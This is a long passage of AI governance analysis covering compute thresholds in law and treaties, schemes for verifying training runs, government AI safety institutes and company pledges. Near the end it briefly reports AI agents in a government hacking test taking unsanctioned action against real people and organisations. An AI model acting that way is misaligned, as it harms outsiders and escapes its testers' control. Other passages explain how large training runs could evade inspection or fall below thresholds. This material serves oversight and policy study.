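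GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of 10^25 and a three-hundredth of 10^26, the two thresholds that appear most often in law. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above 10^25 but less than half of 10^26.

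The cost of a run can be estimated from the same arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, a common chip for this work in 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $125 million. Their estimate is $70 million, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much work per hour. *Frontier AI Regulation* had put the cost at close to or above $100 million. None of these figures includes staff costs.

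### Why a number of operations appealed to regulators

An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. The paper argued that such a rule is simple and objective. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know before training begins whether they will exceed the threshold. More capable models also tend to use more training compute, and a company that can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply with regulation. The paper called for clearly exempting everyone below the threshold, so that academics and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them.

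Compute is also easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud-computing company can report how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

The appendix also identified two weaknesses. First, better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable every year, so the appendix suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. Second, someone might download a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and train it further. To prevent this, regulators could set minimal conditions for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

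### Older limits on computers and chips

Governments limited computing power long before anyone proposed regulating AI training. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as Russia and China. From 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell military buyers in these countries a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 million.

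The American controls of October 2022 on chip exports to China used a similar method. They covered chips that exceeded a certain processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the government extended the controls to cover chips like the A800.

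These rules limit the speed of hardware, whereas a training threshold limits the total number of operations in one training run. An A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, according to Heim and Koessler, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A developer with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them or running them longer. A data centre may also exceed a hardware limit without training any large model, because the same chips are also used to answer users' questions.

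Two 2018 publications brought compute into the discussion of AI policy. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" counted the operations in well-known training runs and found that the largest total had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later thresholds used this quantity, but OpenAI offered it as a measure of progress and did not propose a limit. In "Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence", Tim Hwang argued that studies of AI's social effects had neglected hardware, and examined how chip designs and supply chains could shape AI's future.

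### How inspectors could verify a training run

Rival states will accept a threshold only if each can check that the others respect it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to do this in March 2023. Its title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had trained the year before. The scheme works in three parts:

1. Chips in data centres occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
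2. The developer keeps detailed records of each training run. When inspectors find a snapshot, the developer must prove which run produced it and that the run followed the rules.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 1 per cent of a country's AI chips and leaves a snapshot on each. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A run on a hundredth as many chips would probably escape the same inspection, so the method suits rules that apply only to very large runs.

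The scheme depends on technology that was not ready. A chip's owner has physical access to it and may tamper with the software that takes the snapshots. Developers would also need a way to prove their records are genuine without revealing trade secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) still describes two broad approaches, controlling where AI hardware goes and changing its design. Tracking chips is easier to start because it can cover existing ones, but a record of who owns a chip does not show what it is computing.

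### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that ban

A developer whose model exceeds a threshold may have to report or test it, or the model may be illegal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) uses one threshold for each purpose. Anyone who develops or uses a system trained with more than 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk estimates. Member states would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

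GPT-3 falls between these thresholds, so even a business that only used it would have had duties. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal to possess. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and an international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most large-scale training in shorter formats, so a literal reading would exclude most of the work the draft is meant to limit.

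PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty that forbids training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 itself would meet this definition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also describes a treaty by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

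| Proposal or law | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap | 10^21 | Safeguards for developers and users |
| Global compute cap | 10^24 | Ban |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues' example | 10^24 | Licence |
| PauseAI's treaty | 10^25 | Ban unless someone can guarantee safety |
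| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing and other duties |
| US order (rescinded) | 10^26 | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports, mainly for large companies |

The treaty proposals attach the most severe consequences to the lowest thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend instead that stricter requirements apply at higher thresholds. Similarly, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too crude a measure of risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. If a harmless model exceeds a reporting threshold, its developer has to file some paperwork, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from building it.

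Supporters of a ban reply that the alternatives are worse. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes thresholds that would trigger a global pause, tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. A compute limit at least applies before such dangers appear. This argument is convincing only if the next large model might cause an irreversible catastrophe. For misuse that societies can detect and correct, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would sacrifice a great deal to prevent harms that lighter rules could also reduce.

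### The numbers in law

Belfield, writing in September 2024, described 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The US order of October 2023 introduced this threshold and required developers to notify the government of planned training runs above it, describe how they protected the weights, and share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, so the order mostly concerned future models. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, before it had applied to many of them.

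The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must tell the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

American states kept the 10^26 threshold but experimented with other conditions. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations only if their training compute cost more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. It also covered versions of such models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The cost condition would have exempted more and more models as chips became cheaper.

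SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the cost condition. Most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators had raised this threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 in order to overcome opposition. A state department must review the law's definitions every year.

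The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by how much they spent on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The act now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

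*Frontier AI Regulation* supported using compute partly because it indicated that a company could afford to comply. Revenue measures this more directly, but a new company with billions from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the duties in both states.

Legislators also had to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and that counting it every time would be impractical because many companies fine-tune the same model. The laws count more operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic data, which is training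 text written by another model. The broader count looks wiser now that developers rely more on post-training, although it makes the total harder to check.

### More ability from fewer operations

Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem for any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would require about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Chips also become cheaper, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, puts the combined fall in the cost of a GPT-4-level model at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million three years later.

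Some leading models already fall below the legal thresholds. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight frontier models, including two from Chinese companies, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba trained the model family on which QwQ-32B is based on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures leave out later reinforcement learning, but they are about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

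Models can also use more compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and this work does not count towards its training total. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two, in which each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

Effective power of ten = power of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × power of ten in extra use

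A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much compute per task would therefore perform like one trained with about 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8 FLOP. In practice, the gains are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping after a certain point. Still, a user who needs the extra ability for only a few important tasks may be able to afford the extra compute.

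A threshold could also count the compute used to run a model, but Ord explains that this would be awkward because present thresholds apply to the model itself, and this one would depend on what each customer did with it. The problem is smaller when developers run a model to help train their next one, since the preamble to the EU's AI Act already counts some of that compute.

Distillation also weakens thresholds, because the operations that produced the teacher model do not count towards the student's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to reach comparable abilities while staying below a threshold. It adds that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, so a small group with little compute can change a published model considerably.

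### A poor measure of risk or a useful filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, became one of the strongest critics of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower figure. Some harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data, increase with scale but occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold. Hooker also objects that the laws do not specify precisely how to count FLOP, so companies could exploit the gaps.

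Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took roughly five times as much compute to train. Ranking the two models by compute still puts the weaker one first, but the gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

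Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. It correlates with a model's loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They answer Hooker by arguing that the threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that test results should then determine what safeguards a model needs. Other laws use simple measures in this way. The EU, for example, requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million users in the Union, although the number of users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

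This defence works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because tests can clear them, but less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter exempts them from testing. The EU partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate such models individually. California has only its annual review, which might change the definition long after a model's release. Heim and Koessler also thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. That was reasonable before the first reasoning models appeared later in 2024, but Ord's calculation makes it much less certain.

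### Which way a threshold should move

Both sides agree that thresholds need revising, but they disagree about the direction. The global compute cap would fall as algorithms improve, because developers would then need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. Belfield expected the 10^26 threshold to rise as companies built larger models, so that it affected only the few most advanced systems.

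A fixed threshold works less well over time, because it covers many models that are no longer exceptional, while efficient ones could still fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. The paper also considers a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and older models would drop out even if they were still dangerous.

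Hooker also favours a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year and combined with several measures of performance. Ord suggests keeping 10^26 for most models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Both proposals would cover some of the models missed under a single fixed threshold, but they give up part of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

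Recent treaty proposals have kept fixed thresholds low. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would allow anyone to carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. An international agency could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology if two-thirds of its executive council agreed. GPT-3's training in 2020 used about thirty times the 10^22 FLOP limit, so the draft would put even models of that size under international control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a less drastic approach, in which exceeding a compute threshold leads to audits and the safety institutes can pause development only if the result is unacceptable.

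### How new the idea was

Wilson's "threshold of danger" already contained part of the idea of setting thresholds by the computing power used in training. Export control laws had also included limits on computing power decades before anyone applied such limits to an AI institution.

The idea of using the total number of operations in one training run as a legal trigger was probably new. OpenAI had measured these totals in 2018 but attached no rule to them, and the controls of October 2022 applied to chips. This conclusion is less certain than some others, because research on compute as a policy tool was already active before 2023 and may contain an earlier proposal. Such thresholds have been adopted more widely in domestic law than through diplomacy. The European threshold applies in 27 countries, but no global treaty limits or regulates training by the amount of compute.

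## Government institutes that test AI themselves

An AI safety institute is a government body that employs researchers to run its own tests on the most advanced models and advises its government on the results. Finding out what a model can do also takes powerful computers and access to the model, whereas an official can compare a training run with a compute threshold by reading a company's records. Britain launched an institute and the United States announced one during the Bletchley Park summit, and both governments have since renamed theirs.

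Other public bodies do related work with different powers or staff:

| Body | Main work | Difference from an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the European Commission under the AI Act | Enforces rules | Can compel companies to act, and may rely on their own tests |
| Standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | Writes technical specifications | Usually leaves testing to others |
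| Advisory panel, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI | Assesses existing research | Does not test models |
| Research funder, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Pays for research | Needs no testers of its own |

Some of these differences are small in practice. The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and the British institute has provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Testing is more clearly separate from regulation. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

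### Who would do the inspecting

Wilson's treaty included international inspectors, and Chesterman's agency included forensic experts. Neither plan explained where these people would come from, whose computers they would use or how they would get access to a model that its developer had not released. Nuclear inspectors can learn to measure uranium from established textbooks, but in 2023 most people who understood the newest AI models worked for the companies that built them.

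Ho and colleagues recognised part of the problem. They noted that AI safety researchers were very scarce, and that their AI Safety Project might not get enough access to models. They also discussed inspections of data centres, but not who would have the skill to do them.

A few earlier proposals had dealt more directly with governments' lack of expertise. In 2014 Ryan Calo, an American law professor, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would bring engineers into government to advise other agencies on robots and AI, but would not make rules, at least at first. The international panel that Kemp and others proposed in 2019 would have measured and tracked progress in AI. In 2021 the policy researcher Charlotte Stix sketched several versions of a European AI agency and treated its staff and infrastructure as a basic design choice, alongside its purpose and membership.

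### Whittlestone and Clark's plan for monitoring AI

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, the fullest forerunner of the 2023 proposals for such institutes. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

Proposals for government testing institutes started from the concern that companies kept surprising governments. Facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before officials understood them, although researchers had worked on the underlying technology for years. Governments mostly learned about AI by calling meetings of experts, which was slow and haphazard. In economic policy, by contrast, they could rely on regular statistics such as the inflation rate.

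Whittlestone and Clark distinguished between measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a particular question, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement so officials can see changes. For example, a single test might show that AI can help hackers. Repeated tests could show that AI for attack was improving faster than AI for defence, which might lead a government to put more money into defence.

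Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and progress in AI research. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark suggested running such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products. Governments could follow research progress through published papers, scores on standard tests, and the data, money and compute that went into new systems. Citing research on scaling laws, they argued that compute was especially informative about language models, because a government that knew who was using the most compute could tell early which companies were likely to build the most capable models.

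Officials could use the information to check whether products met legal requirements, publish rankings that rewarded fairer systems, compare their country's AI industry with others, direct research funding and spot new dangers early.

Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for keeping the core of this work inside government, although universities or contractors could have done much of it. The results would be more likely to answer policymakers' questions. The staff would gain skills that other departments could draw on. The government could also reuse its tools for new purposes without depending on outsiders. Contractors could still help, as long as the government set the goals and kept control of the main data and software.

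They thought such a body was most likely to fail by producing measurements that nobody in government used. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each meeting the needs of a particular department. One pilot would hold competitions to find flaws in widely used image recognition systems, and another would record cases in which AI had caused harm. The plan could range from more money for existing teams to a new department. They predicted that without some version of it, new products would keep surprising governments, which would respond with hurried laws, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests.

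An AI safety institute does much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, but differs greatly in the access it needs. They wrote in a footnote that governments would test what any customer could buy and would not seek "privileged access to corporate information". The later institutes need such access because they aim to test models before they go on sale. The 2021 plan also covered AI in general and did not include an international body.

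Some of the people involved in the events of 2023 already knew the plan. Whittlestone and Clark had thanked Dario Amodei, Matt Clifford and Lewis Ho for comments on drafts of their paper. Clifford advised the British government on setting up its taskforce, and Ho was lead author on *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. When the British institute opened, Amodei stressed the need for government capacity to "measure and monitor" AI models. These connections do not prove that Whittlestone and Clark's paper led to the institute.

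### How a taskforce became an institute

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, describes the British taskforce as a joint effort with industry to make Britain competitive in foundation models and spread their use in the economy and public services, not as a testing body. It was modelled on the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Safety was one of its aims, but the money was for infrastructure and public procurement.

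The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement, made safety research a key focus before the summit and said that AI companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models, partly to help the taskforce develop better tests. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Other parts of its original mission, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science and technology ministry.

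The taskforce's first shortage was of skilled staff. When Hogarth arrived in June, the ministry employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student who had paused his studies. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) counted 50 years of such experience across the team, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) reported 150, though years of experience are a crude measure of ability. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest task, because companies offered much higher pay, more prestige and more to learn. The taskforce also relied on outside specialists, including the Alignment Research Center team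 that had tested GPT-4.

The institute had priority use of the AI Research Resource, a £300 million public computing network that included new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The government also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it.

Access to models remained voluntary. Companies had promised it to the taskforce, and in the AI Safety Institute's founding document the government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute. The promises had some effect, since the institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024.

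### Whether the proposals or the governments came first

The British taskforce existed by April 2023, before the main academic proposals, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, came out in July. The second paper proposed four bodies, none of which was a national testing institute. It mentioned the taskforce as an early effort that might grow into an international research programme, or even develop frontier AI itself.

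However, the April taskforce did not become an institute until November, and outsiders may have influenced what it became. Shevlane and colleagues published their testing procedure in May. On 13 June, five days before Hogarth's appointment, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel. The proposal had support from past leaders of both main parties, as Tony Blair is a former Labour prime minister and William Hague a former Conservative leader.

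Blair and Hague argued that a government cannot regulate what it does not understand. They wrote that official advisers had not noticed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Sentinel would test the most capable models, work out which tests were worth doing, and keep some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would also look for AI designs that people could more easily understand and control. Companies might hand over their code voluntarily at first and later by law. Blair and Hague considered the taskforce's £100 million far too little because it was less than a tenth of what Google DeepMind spent in a year.

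The proposal for Sentinel also connected the national laboratory to an international institution. Other countries could join Sentinel, and within five years it would become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the IAEA. Companies might have to complete Sentinel's tests before supplying member governments with models above a certain level of capability. The institute that Britain founded in November has staff and computers like those proposed for Sentinel, but none of these powers.

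### The American institute

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the day before the British launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's tasks as helping to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and giving researchers places to study new risks. It therefore began more like a standards body than the British institute did, which grew out of a research team. Within about a year, it had set up a consortium of some 280 members, according to the US Department of Commerce.

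In April 2024 the governments of the two institutes agreed to cooperate on tests, standards and research so that each could use the other's work. The AI Security Institute later reported that joint testing had begun.

### New names and narrower aims

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes the change to a broader mandate that covers security as well as safety. That explanation is doubtful, because the institute's 2023 founding document already covered both. The mandate narrowed in at least one respect, since the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias, one of its original subjects for testing.

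In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about testing. The abbreviation had changed again, to CAISSI, by October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a new test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. The institute worked with the company Scale on the test, so part of the government's testing capacity comes from the private sector.

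Both institutes are independent of companies, but they are parts of government, and new ministers or officials can redirect them. This matters for an international arrangement because other countries may rely on work that the host government later decides to stop.

American policy also limits what others can learn. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. A month later it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign government cannot judge whether to accept a test result if it does not know what method the testers were supposed to use.

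### The international network

In May 2024 the British institute said it wanted to build a network of similar bodies to divide up the work and spare companies from dealing with each country separately. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

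The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of testing. Dropping "safety" probably also made it easier for the US government to stay, since it had already removed the word from its own institute's name.

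The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It explains how outside testers can choose an existing test, run it and look for errors. Some of this advice affects whether countries can compare results. Testers should score every model's answers the same way, but they may need to word the questions differently for each model to find out the most it can do. A prompt that works well for one model may hide another's ability. Testers should therefore record each change and its effect on the result.

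The guidance covers only tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of how much more a model helps people than an ordinary internet search does. These are among the most important tests for severe risks. The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

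Some pairs of countries cooperate more closely. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information about the abilities and risks of frontier models and work on compatible security standards. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, but have not promised to carry them out. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance.

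### Whether national testers can replace an international institution

The network has advantages over a treaty organisation. Governments set it up about a year after the first institutes, without ratification or a new headquarters, and it survived the change of US president in January 2025. It can also use experts whom an international agency would struggle to recruit. Belfield saw the network as an early stage of an international AI agency, which could grow out of allies cooperating on tests. The July guidance is a modest step in that direction because it does some of the standard-setting that Ho and colleagues assigned to their governance organisation.

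The network cannot monitor compliance because its members have no common obligations. If the British institute found a serious danger in an unreleased American model, it could warn the company, British ministers and its American counterpart, but it could not delay the release. The US government might be able to, as it showed when it restricted access to frontier models in 2026, but membership of the network does not oblige it to act. The European Union is a partial exception among the members because the AI Act gives the Commission legal powers over companies that sell the most capable models in Europe.

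When access is voluntary, a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse it, and an institute can only ask to test models it knows about. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It therefore recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of AI hardware, and that the law protect employees who reveal problems. The reporting requirements would give institutes a reliable list of models to test.

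An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise a company publicly, in case it loses access to the next model. The British institute has still published unfavourable results about OpenAI's newest models, but it is harder to know what institutes agree to leave out of their published results.

Most countries have no institute. The network covers 35 countries, counting every EU member state, but it does not include China, whose companies make some of the leading models, or Brazil, whose regulator might want to rely on a British test. Countries outside the network depend on what its members publish. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build weapons or get around a model's safeguards. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean that outsiders learn least about the most serious dangers.

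The testers need oversight too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An agent can act across borders during a test as easily as after release, so one government's test might harm another country. The July guidance does not cover this because agents are outside its scope.

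### How new the idea was

The idea of a government body that measures AI predates 2023. Whittlestone and Clark proposed one in 2021, and NIST was already testing facial recognition. The new application of the idea was to connect such bodies to an international institution. Blair and Hague described that connection in June 2023, and governments created a looser version in 2024 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

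Privileged access is the more original part. Whittlestone and Clark had expressly ruled it out, and the earlier international designs had not specified how inspectors would examine an unreleased model. The idea of having a government's own researchers test such models may therefore have been new in 2023, although an earlier proposal may exist among the many plans for domestic regulation.

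## AI companies as parties to international arrangements

Government institutes can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In 2023 companies began to promise this access publicly, sometimes to several governments at once, and some proposals gave them a formal place in international institutions. A company can have four different roles in such an arrangement:

- Subject of rules that states make. States agree on a standard, and each state applies it to its own companies. Airlines follow ICAO's standards in this way.
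- Adviser. The company supplies knowledge and governments decide. The UN advisory body on AI of October 2023 included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, who served in a personal capacity.
- Signatory of a political commitment. The company publicly promises to do something, sometimes in the same document as governments.
- Member with a vote. The company helps to make decisions that bind others.

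### Why companies sign pledges instead of treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states. States can also make treaties with international organisations, but not with companies. In a 1952 case over Iran's nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the company's 1933 agreement with Iran was a treaty as well as a contract, because the two governments had negotiated over it at the League of Nations. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

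States can still design an organisation that gives companies a vote. Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network from the 1970s, rested on two linked agreements. States joined the main treaty, and each state either signed the operating agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to do so. The United States named Comsat, a private company. Each signatory's votes on the governing board depended on its share of the investment, so Comsat could outvote the representatives of many governments.

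A company that signs a political commitment takes on no duty under international law. Breaking the commitment mainly puts its reputation at risk, although national law can add legal consequences. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. A company can also make a separate agreement with a public body. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.

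### Companies in earlier arrangements

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an organisation whose members would be states. Companies would contribute expertise and be regulated domestically. They described modern regulation as "co-creation" between regulators and the rest of society, and urged companies to see it as a chance to bring their interests into the rules early. This would make companies influential advisers without requiring them to sign any agreement.

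Outside AI, companies already had larger roles. Governments advise ICANN, the internet domain name body, through a committee, while the companies that run and sell domain names choose one of its sixteen voting directors. ICANN also has contracts with these companies and can end a contract if the company breaks its terms. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, admits companies as "sector members", which pay fees and help write technical standards, but only states vote on its treaties and elect its leaders.

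The Partnership on AI was an early attempt at cooperation within the industry. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and charities and universities later joined. It had no power over its members. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change how the companies behaved.

Two diplomatic initiatives then put companies and governments on the same list of supporters. In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles that about fifty states and more than two hundred companies supported at launch. The Christchurch Call followed in May 2019, two months after a gunman livestreamed on Facebook his attack on two mosques in New Zealand. It listed commitments for governments, for online companies and for both together. Seventeen countries, the European Commission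 and eight companies supported it at the start.

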